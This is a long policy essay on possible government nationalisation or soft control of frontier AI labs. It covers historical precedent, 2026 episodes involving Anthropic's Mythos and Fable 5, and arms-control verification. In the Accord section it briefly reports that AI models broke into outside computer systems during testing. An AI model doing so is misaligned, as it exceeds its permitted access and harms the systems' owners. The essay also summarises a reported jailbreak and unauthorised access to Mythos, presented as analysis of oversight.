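The army took charge of the bomb project in 1942, but companies and universities did most of the work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state. Subsidiaries of Eastman Kodak and Union Carbide ran the main uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory. The government owned the plants, paid the costs and decided what each contractor could know. DuPont, which critics had attacked for its profits in the First World War, agreed to a fee of one dollar. A Manhattan Project for AI, if it followed the original, would therefore be closer to a large set of government contracts than to a nationalised industry.

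The state monopoly came after the war, when Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The Act gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material and of the plants that produced it. It also ended private patents on atomic weapons. Contractors kept running the plants and laboratories, but now for a permanent government agency.

The Act's secrecy rules went further than ordinary classification. They covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing the materials for them or using those materials for power, unless the Commission chose to release it. The rules applied even to an idea that a private scientist had at home without government money, which is why lawyers later called such information "born secret". The rules' constitutional limits are still unclear. In 1979 the government won a court order stopping *The Progressive*,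 a small magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

These rules might cover an AI model's answers about bomb design, but not how the model itself works, so Congress would have to pass a new law to make AI research secret from the moment it is created.

The Act also cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped persuade the Americans in 1941 that a bomb was possible and had then worked on it with them. President Roosevelt had promised Winston Churchill in 1944 that their countries would keep cooperating after the war, but few people in Washington knew about the promise when Congress passed the Act. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958. If the American government took control of AI, it could cut off allies in the same way, and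 some of them would presumably try to build their own models.

Congress soon loosened the monopoly. In 1954 it let private companies own reactors under licence, because it wanted a nuclear power industry.

### What is different about AI

The government paid for nearly all of the Manhattan Project, about $2 billion, and in 1946 hardly any company had an atomic business to lose. The AI industry, by contrast, has more than $1 trillion in private funding and a workforce in the tens of thousands, according to Cheng and Katzke's *Soft Nationalization*. They also point out that Google, Microsoft and Meta have built AI into the rest of their businesses. A government could buy a standalone company such as Anthropic more easily than it could separate Google DeepMind from Google.

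AI models also have a huge civilian market, whereas a bomb's only customer is the government. A government that moved the best researchers and chips to a secret site would take them away from services people use every day, and it would have to replace the revenue that helps pay for the research.

Foreign staff are a less obvious difference, because the Manhattan Project depended on them too. Many of its leading physicists were refugees from Europe, and some, like Klaus Fuchs, came from Germany, the country the Americans were racing. But these refugees wanted the Nazis defeated. Harris and Harris say that a large fraction of the researchers in leading American AI laboratories are Chinese nationals, and that Beijing uses people's family and financial ties to China to gather intelligence. Requiring security clearances could keep out some spies but also exclude many of the people who know how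 to do the work.

Governments leave most military technology in private hands. An air force needs steel, electronics and jet fuel for its fighter aircraft, but it does not have to own the steel mills. It keeps the last few steps secret, such as the design of the aircraft. If AGI is mainly a general input like electricity, an army can buy it and guard only its own uses of it. But if a single model can find holes in an enemy's defences or run a research programme by itself, it is close to a finished weapon, and the government needs to guard the file containing its weights. Much of the disagreement about nationalisation depends on which description turns out to be more accurate.

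### The argument over a national project

#### Why some expect or want one

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the American government would be running an AGI project by late 2026, 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred core researchers in a secure location. His main reason was that no startup could protect superintelligence from foreign spies. He thought defence contracts or voluntary agreements might be enough, without full state ownership. Late 2026 has arrived without such a project.

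The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further in its 2024 report and urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It asked Congress to fund multi-year contracts with leading AI and cloud companies and to give their supplies the highest defence priority. This arrangement would resemble the wartime one with DuPont more than the monopoly of 1946.

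Harris and Harris make the security case in more detail. They fear that an American company will get close to superintelligence, Chinese spies will copy what they need, and saboteurs will then quietly slow the Americans while Chinese companies complete the work. They argue that the United States has no real lead until the laboratories are secure. They want officials to plan a national project now, because the secure data centres and supply chains it would need take years to build.

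A merged project might also end the race between American companies, and with it their reason to skimp on security and safety. That benefit would be smaller if the merger made the race with China more hostile.

#### Why others oppose one

Cheng and Katzke think American policymakers would see a takeover as a threat to their country's lead, because it would replace several competing laboratories with one and remove the rewards that attract investors and staff. They also expect companies and their shareholders to fight a takeover in court and in Congress. *The Manhattan Trap*, which Katzke also co-wrote, warns that a national project might provoke an attack.

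If a company's secret lead is only a few months, rivals could also catch up before the government finishes building a new secure site. The government could move faster by adding guards, inspectors and better computer security to the company's existing buildings, but then it would have little need to merge the laboratories.

The most serious objection is that a single project would give very few people control of the world's strongest AI, and the president might be the only person able to overrule them. Harris and Harris accept this and want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that nobody can use superintelligence alone. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether there should be a national project, proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts that could stop a training run. The project would also have to prove it was safe before each new stage and give its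 staff a protected way to dissent. Such a board could work only if the president obeyed it, and a president who believed that China was about to win might not.

Companies probably cannot keep out a determined foreign state by themselves, which is a strong argument for more government involvement in security. It is a weaker argument for merging the companies, because the government can require security without choosing who does the research.

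### Soft nationalisation

Cheng and Katzke expect Washington to get most of what it wants without a takeover. They call this soft nationalisation, in which the state gradually gains control through many separate powers while private owners keep the company. They list 13 groups of these powers. Officials could work permanently in a laboratory, as inspectors do at nuclear power plants, or take seats on its board. They could require security clearances for researchers, limit their foreign travel, approve each large training run, or hold a switch that shuts the model down.

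In one invented scenario, American spies learn in 2029 that China has made a breakthrough in swarms of armed drones. Washington responds by making AI companies work on military projects, vetting their staff, restricting what they can tell foreigners, and placing its own people on their boards, but it doesn't buy any of them. Full ownership appears only in another scenario, set in 2035, where a biotech startup's AI makes it easy to design extremely deadly viruses. The government buys the startup and bans similar research elsewhere. Buying a small startup in that situation is much more plausible than buying a company as large as Microsoft.

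The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concludes that soft nationalisation has already begun in the United States and expects it to proceed in three stages. The government first gets to see what companies are doing, then gains a say over which models they release and to whom, and finally builds some of their work into its own classified operations. Outright ownership would become a serious option only if these steps failed or a crisis made them look inadequate.

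The article lists four events that could speed this up:

- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold of danger.
- The government finds out too late about a major advance.
- The armed forces come to depend on a company's models.
- China makes a breakthrough or finds a way around American chip controls.

A secret breakthrough could bring about the first two together. Hiding it might delay government control, as Bostrom's argument suggests, but officials who later discovered a dangerous secret might decide they could not trust private owners at all. Telling officials early and in confidence is probably safer for a company that wants to stay independent.

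One danger of soft nationalisation is that officials can improvise it from one crisis to the next without anyone deciding who has the final say over a model. The Cairo Review adds that foreign customers may turn to Chinese open-weight models if they fear Washington will suddenly cut off their access to American ones.

#### A partnership with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between AI companies, the United States and its allies. They would begin with a pilot project, invest more if it went well, and gradually bring other projects into it. They would then train the most advanced models only at a few heavily protected sites. Members would join partly to get access to scarce AI chips. Belfield expects this to be safer and more legitimate than a project run by a single country or by companies alone, and less threatening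 to outsiders. It would also avoid a repeat of 1946, when the United States ended its nuclear cooperation with Britain.

The plan assumes that progress will keep depending on more computing power. Belfield says the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made giant data centres less important. The plan would therefore suit a breakthrough from a huge training run better than one from a new method. A partnership with many members would also have more people who could leak a secret, and Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

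### The 2026 debate about ownership

Much of the talk about public ownership in 2026 had little to do with secrets or security. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on 18 June. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock, on the largest American AI companies. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote the shares. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues mainly that it is fair for AI's wealth to benefit everyone because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge.

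Sam Altman of OpenAI met Sanders in early June and supported public shareholdings but not a 50% stake, according to Cappelletti and Kim (2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*). The next month, Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Altman was suggesting 5% from each leading company. President Trump also liked the idea, which he called a "partnership with the American public". Vice President Vance said that Trump would rather give people a stake than hand out cash, according to Tom's Hardware (*Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*).

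A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each American. It would give the government a share of the profits but no power to stop a release or find out about an internal model, unless the deal included special rights. The Sanders commission, by contrast, would have half the votes and could block decisions it thought harmful. But a company could still hide a breakthrough from its shareholders, and the commission's seven public appointees might be an awkward group to trust with the secret.

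Sharing wealth can also conflict with protecting security. A state that owns half of an AI company earns more when the company sells its best models widely, but it may want to keep those models off the market if it is worried about cyberattacks. If the government depended on the dividends, it might be slower to stop a dangerous release.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman is concerned mainly with security. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with a few very rich people, some of whose own researchers think it might kill everyone. This is a stronger reason for full control than Sanders's, but readers may wonder whether the government is more trustworthy than the people it would replace. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* suggests a takeover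 if investors turn away from the companies. The companies would also cost less to buy at that point.

Adam Thierer rejects all of these proposals in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He expects that if the government owned part of the industry, officials would choose which companies and technical approaches to support, which would weaken competition and slow innovation. Broad taxes could share the wealth and general regulations could deal with the risks without public ownership. Thierer uses "soft nationalisation" for shareholdings and profit-sharing, whereas Cheng and Katzke include security rules and permits, so the two sides sometimes argue about different things. Taxes are a good answer to Sanders, but they don't help a government find out whether a company has built something dangerous. General regulations would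 help with that only if they covered unreleased models.

### How China directs companies it does not own

China's government can direct its AI companies without buying them. The Cairo Review describes how the government registers models, reviews companies' data and cybersecurity, allocates computing power, buys companies' services and draws them into projects with state-owned firms. Communist Party officials can also tell managers what they want. A small shareholding can add to this control. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Altman's 5% would not necessarily give Washington as much influence.

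Beijing has good reasons not to go further. Its leading laboratories need foreign customers, talented engineers who could work elsewhere, and enough freedom to try things that officials would not think of. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalised laboratory could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. It notes that Chinese policy documents promise better pay for researchers and support for private firms. It also finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved with the armed forces, although a senior American official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's armed forces.

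A Chinese company would find it hard to hide a breakthrough from Beijing for long, but officials could let the company keep its owners and name while they decided who could use the model. If that failed, they would probably tighten licences and put more of their own people inside the company before taking it over. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider harsher measures in a crisis over Taiwan, or if a vital company refused to cooperate. In its view, the most important trigger may be evidence that an American laboratory has crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms with other priorities. Washington might then take the tighter Chinese controls as proof of a military project. Some Chinese analysts already interpret Anthropic's work with the National Security Agency in the same way.

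## What the US government did about withheld AI capabilities in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice had to respond to an AI capability that its developers thought too dangerous to release freely. The government improvised much of its response both times. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's Mythos and its public version off the market. In December, after months of private talks with officials, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses they had found in internet cryptography.

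### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic (2026) announced Mythos on 7 April as part of Project Glasswing, a programme that let chosen organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase were among the partners. In tests, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. It was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

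Between 40 and 50 organisations had access at first, and Anthropic named only about a dozen of them. Axios' *Scoop* reported that one of the others was the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own. British officials had access through the UK's AI Security Institute.

The NSA evidently thought Mythos too useful to do without, even though the Defense Department, to which it belongs, was then arguing in court that using Anthropic's products threatened national security. The dispute began over a contract in which the Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk",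 which barred the armed forces from using its models and defence contractors from using them in government work, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*. Anthropic sued in response to the Pentagon's declaration.

In late April, meanwhile, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to the model, which would have brought the total to about 120. Officials worried about misuse. They also feared that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve so many customers without slowing the government's own work, which suggests they already thought the government should get priority in using a private company's model. But on 2 June the company admitted about 150 more organisations after several weeks of work with the government and others, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).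 By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

Anthropic had restricted Mythos to carefully chosen partners, but it lost control of who was using the model within hours of the announcement, when a few members of a private online forum got in without permission. Weeks later, it was still unclear how they had done it. There is no report that they took the weights.

### The order of 12 June

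In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It was Mythos 5, the latest version of Mythos, with added safeguards to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Before the launch, American and British government testers, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to get around the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

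At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic, which investors had recently valued at $965 billion, received a letter from the Commerce Department forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so that evening it switched off both models, its best products, for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed on sale.

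#### What an "is informed" letter does

The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring it to get a licence for a particular item or customer. Ordinary export controls are published rules that apply to every company, but an "is informed" letter applies only to its recipient, and the department can send one without first publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. The department keeps the letters private, and it did not publish the one to Anthropic.

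Such a letter suits a government that has just learned of a dangerous capability, because it works quickly without publicly revealing what the danger is. But outsiders then cannot judge whether the danger is real.

The department relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation meant to keep technology away from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thinks the department stretched its powers in several ways:

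- It had never before controlled an AI model itself, as opposed to the model's weights or source code.
- It treated using a model over the internet as an export, contrary to its own opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give it this power, which suggests that it did not already have it.
- It used a rule about a few hostile countries to shut out every foreigner in the world.

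An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the order 18 days after issuing it, so the courts may never decide whether it was lawful. Other AI companies therefore have to assume they could get a similar order.

#### Why the government acted

The stated reason was a jailbreak, a way to make a model ignore its safeguards. Sy and Hudgins, of the American broadcaster PBS, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials on the day of the order that researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells its own models.

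Both sides agree that there was a jailbreak but disagree about how much it mattered. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had dismissed the problem and refused to fix it. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said the technique consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and had found a few minor, already known flaws that other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Amrith Ramkumar, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, told PBS that many security experts who had seen the researchers' report thought the government had overreacted. On the public evidence, the jailbreak looks like a weak reason to withdraw a product worldwide.

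Suspicion of China may have mattered more. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls. Both statements could be true, because officials might have wanted to protect the source of their information. The suspicion would also fit the department's use of a rule about foreign military intelligence. But the claim comes from one unnamed person, and it was unclear which group was involved or how it had gained access.

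Some critics thought the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied that this was the motive. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from "extreme national-security hawkery". Revenge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because officials were also putting pressure on Anthropic's competitors. On 26 June another AI developer announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models first to a small group of trusted partners.

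#### How the order ended

The government withdrew its controls in stages. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the ban on Mythos 5. Until then, the controls had barred some of the company's staff from using its best models, which may have slowed its research as well as its sales. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

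In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to DW. Lutnick explained that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic got its products back, and the government probably gained more influence over how the company tests them, without having to defend a worldwide licence requirement in court.

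The episode gave other developers a reason to say less about the dangers of their models. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, blamed Anthropic for describing Mythos as a weapon: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." A company that kept quiet about the same abilities might have sold the model without trouble, at least until someone else noticed them. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, warned that the order would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home, and they would take their practical judgement with them.

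### A bigger role for security officials

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for companies and officials to cooperate on releasing powerful models. Ramkumar said the order gave national security and cybersecurity officials a much bigger role in examining models before release. The administration had previously been hands-off with AI companies, and Ramkumar thought Mythos had changed the discussion. After the letter, companies knew that officials dissatisfied with the voluntary process could use compulsion.

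#### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four commitments:

1. Companies will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended) during training and use. They will watch for cyber, biological and chemical risks and make sure that models do not break into other systems.
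2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board will oversee all this and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It followed admissions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had got into outside computer systems during testing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and left open the possibility of later laws.

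None of the four commitments requires a company to tell the government what it has found. If a company made a secret breakthrough and kept its commitments, its board and outside auditor would probably learn of it, but government officials might not. An auditor makes a secret harder to keep, because someone outside the company knows about it.

#### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its other members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Michael had publicly attacked Anthropic during the Pentagon dispute. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

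DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that choosing Clayton gave the country's top intelligence official a leading role in domestic technology and economic policy. Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force was focusing on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. This lets officials act without waiting for Congress, but they must rely on laws such as the export controls they had stretched in June.

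VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and says it is not entirely clear why officials hide it. The report does not name its sources or the models. If the report is right, government oversight was much stricter than the light-touch accord suggested.

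Secret reviews let a company tell the NSA about a dangerous ability without alerting its competitors, much as laboratories in Ding's model report hazards in private. But outsiders cannot tell whether officials stopped a model for technical or political reasons. Secret reviews are nearly the opposite of what Anthropic said it wanted in June, which was for the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Secrecy also makes it harder to judge how far each company has got. If the NSA holds back a company's best model for three months, rivals who look only at released models will underestimate the company's progress by three months.

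### The weaknesses in internet cryptography

Banks, websites and messaging services protect data with cryptography that relies on mathematical problems nobody knows how to solve quickly on today's computers. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them, so NIST, the US standards agency, has approved replacements based on different mathematics, known as post-quantum cryptography. Replacing the old systems takes years. Earlier in 2026 an executive order moved the federal government's deadline for the switch from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), and Google was aiming for 2029.

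AI made the problem more urgent. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration had been discussing it privately with the leading companies since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's AI testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared China would steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies did.

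#### A week of mixed messages

The public learned about the discoveries in the first week of December, from several announcements that seemed to contradict one another. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a chaotic week in which even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was.

| Date | Who | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic | Unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on two of the new post-quantum standards, but it was not practical |
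| 2 December | The NSA alone | AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and operators of sensitive government systems should speed up the switch immediately |
| 2 December | The NSA, the US cyber defence agency and the White House cyber office | There was no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| 2 December | Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft | Organisations should switch as soon as possible |
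| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | The discovery was new and valid, and separate from Anthropic's research of 30 November |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | They had found the weaknesses separately, and the new standards were unaffected |

The timing of Anthropic's research made the confusion worse. On 2 December Otto mistakenly linked the NSA's warning to the attack that Anthropic had published two days earlier. The mistake was understandable, but it made the NSA's advice look foolish, because the agency seemed to be telling people to hurry to adopt the standards that Anthropic had weakened. The British agency corrected the mistake the next day.

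The NSA called the discoveries part of a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, and on the same day it joined the statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). But they can both be true, because the NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. The owner of a diplomatic cable that has to stay secret until 2040 should worry about an attack that becomes possible in 2030, while a bank customer has much less reason to worry because they can change their password long before then. The NSA wrote its own notice for people who run the government's most sensitive networks, while the joint statement was meant to reassure everyone else.

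Investors had little information because nobody would say which algorithms were affected. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed but could not give details. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he told people to assume the problem covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main kinds of public-key cryptography in use. Bitcoin uses elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorised a payment. Its price fell sharply that week, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose.

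#### The joint statement

The *Financial Times* named the two companies on Thursday 3 December, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. The secret had lasted for months, but it became public within about a day of the first official hint.

On Saturday the companies confirmed the report in a statement that Anthropic (2026) published. They said they had found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, had told the government promptly, and had consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name any algorithms, describe their methods, or give the exact dates of their discoveries. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

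The White House promoted the statement, along with one from Clayton praising cooperation between the companies and the government. An American official told Caputo and colleagues that bank accounts were not being drained and that "the world is not ending," but this reassurance did not cover whether the elliptic curves that protect Bitcoin were safe. Bitcoin rose that day from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

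The companies' own plans may be the best public evidence of how serious the weaknesses are. Anthropic and OpenAI know what they found, and they brought forward their switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Switching early is expensive, so it is more convincing than a reassuring statement. It does not prove that an attack is close, because these companies are exceptional targets and would look careless if they ignored their own warning.

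The companies and the government seem to have disagreed about what to do next. Officials had asked for a pause in the research, but the companies publicly defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and added that "American labs are not the only research labs." Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports this argument. A pause in the United States might gain some time, but another laboratory with a similar model could plausibly repeat the work.

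#### What allies were told

The United States told Britain about the discovery through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that it concerned algorithms in current use but would not name them. He expected any attack to remain a national security matter rather than something criminals could use, and said that questions about who had made the discovery were "for NSA". The prime minister's office agreed with the American assessment, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026).

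Britain kept its timetable, under which the most important systems should switch to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030, while the companies were rushing to finish by mid-2027. British officials may have seen less detail than the companies had, or they may have thought a whole country could not move faster. About 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption.

The United States treated Britain much better in December than in June, when its ban on foreigners made no exception for allies and took away a tool that British officials had been using. But the December warning was easier to share than a capability, because the British could act on it without knowing how to attack the cryptography that they should change. There is no public record of which other allies, if any, the Americans told before 2 December.

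### Why neither case tests a hidden breakthrough

In both cases, the developers chose to tell the government about the capability. They had good reasons to, because software companies cannot repair flaws they do not know about, and Anthropic and OpenAI rely on the same cryptography as everyone else. But a company that found a way to train models ten times as efficiently would have no outside victims to warn, and it could lose its lead by telling anyone. The events of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how often companies keep breakthroughs in AI research secret.

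In the 2026 cases, officials seem to have learned about AI capabilities mostly from companies. The companies reported the cryptographic weaknesses themselves, and Amazon reported the jailbreak. The suspected Chinese access to Mythos is a possible exception, but the source of that suspicion is unknown. There is no public case from 2026 in which an American agency discovered an American company's internal advance without help. Successful surveillance might stay secret, but officials would have less need to ask companies for information if they already knew what was in every laboratory.

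The two cases also suggest that officials find it much easier to control a product than a line of research. The Commerce Department could see whether Fable 5 was still on sale. The encryption work that the administration asked companies to stop was going on inside their own buildings, on computers they also used for everything else. The NSA could ask questions and test the models the companies chose to show it, but to be sure the research had stopped, it would have needed to see what the companies' researchers and AI agents were doing every day.

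## Whether rivals can reassure each other

A developer with no secret breakthrough might want to prove that it has none, so that frightened rivals slow down and nobody attacks. It could let in inspectors, but inspectors who see enough to rule out a breakthrough will also see things that a rival could copy or bomb.

### Why states refuse inspectors

States rarely agree to build fewer weapons, even though they could save a great deal of money by doing so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the obstacle is monitoring. Each side needs to see enough to be sure that the other is complying, but a state that reveals too much puts itself in danger. Suppose a state agrees to keep only 100 hidden missile launchers. Inspections would show its enemy where to strike, but without them the enemy couldn't rule out that the state has 200. Often no amount of inspection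 is both informative enough and safe enough, so both sides keep arming.

One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. American intelligence used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, they hit those services' buildings, among other targets.

The United States and the Soviet Union sometimes found a way round the problem. Their 1972 agreements relied on satellites, which let each country count the other's missile silos without entering its territory. After a 1987 treaty banned a class of missiles, American inspectors watched the gate of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. They could X-ray part of a missile's container to check that it did not hold a banned type, but they could not wander around the factory. These methods worked because missiles are large and have no civilian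 use.

AI is a much harder case. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that it falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian AI often work in exactly the same way and the technology runs through the whole economy. Inspectors would therefore have to look into both military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example with watermarks or special hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from valuable markets.

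A cartel could help with drones or targeting software, but it would help much less with a secret breakthrough. A model that speeds up AI research is dangerous to rivals before anyone puts it to military use, and its owner would have no reason to label it.

Contributors to the collection also disagree about how much openness would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the long period of doubt before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks the speed is the danger, because it makes companies cut corners. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, rivals who learn that they are nearly level may take more risks, which is another reason for caution about Kreps's view.

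### What inspectors could check

| What inspectors check | What they need | What a rival could learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Sales records and site visits | Where the data centres are | Undeclared chips |
| Power use | Meter readings | When the owner is training a model | Small clusters, and any new method |
| Large training runs | Records of each run | Training methods | Small experiments |
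| Internal models | Permission to test them | What the best model can do | Models the developer hides |
| New methods | Researchers' notes and code | The methods themselves | Ideas that nobody has written down |

The checks near the top of the table expose the fewest of the developer's secrets, but they are also the least useful for detecting a breakthrough. To rule out a new method, inspectors would have to read the research that the developer most wants to protect.

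Yonadav Shavit suggested a compromise for large training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would regularly save a digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep records of the whole run. Inspectors would pick chips at random, compare their fingerprints with the records, and repeat short stretches of training to check that the records were genuine. They could do this in a data centre that both sides trusted, so that only the verdict left the building. Such a place would be hard to find, since each government would suspect the other of tampering with the chips or the software.

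Random checks of a small share of chips can catch large-scale cheating. Suppose a country declares a million chips and inspectors examine 300 of them at random. If the country is using 10,000 chips for a secret training run, the inspectors have a 95% chance of picking at least one of those chips. The chance falls to 26% if it is using 1,000, which is roughly what a typical new method will need by 2028.

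Monthly checks would raise the second figure to 97% over a year, but the inspectors would still have to recognise forbidden work when they saw it. AI companies run small experiments all the time, and a chip testing a forbidden method looks much like a chip doing permitted work. The sample would also miss any chips the country never declared.

### Why time runs out on a pause

Inspectors have to detect cheating early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that this gets harder during a pause, even if nobody's models improve. In its main example, a leader and a follower that is six months behind both stop developing more capable AI. If the follower secretly resumes while the leader stays paused, it needs 12 months to catch up, because about 80% of its initial progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as it gets closer.

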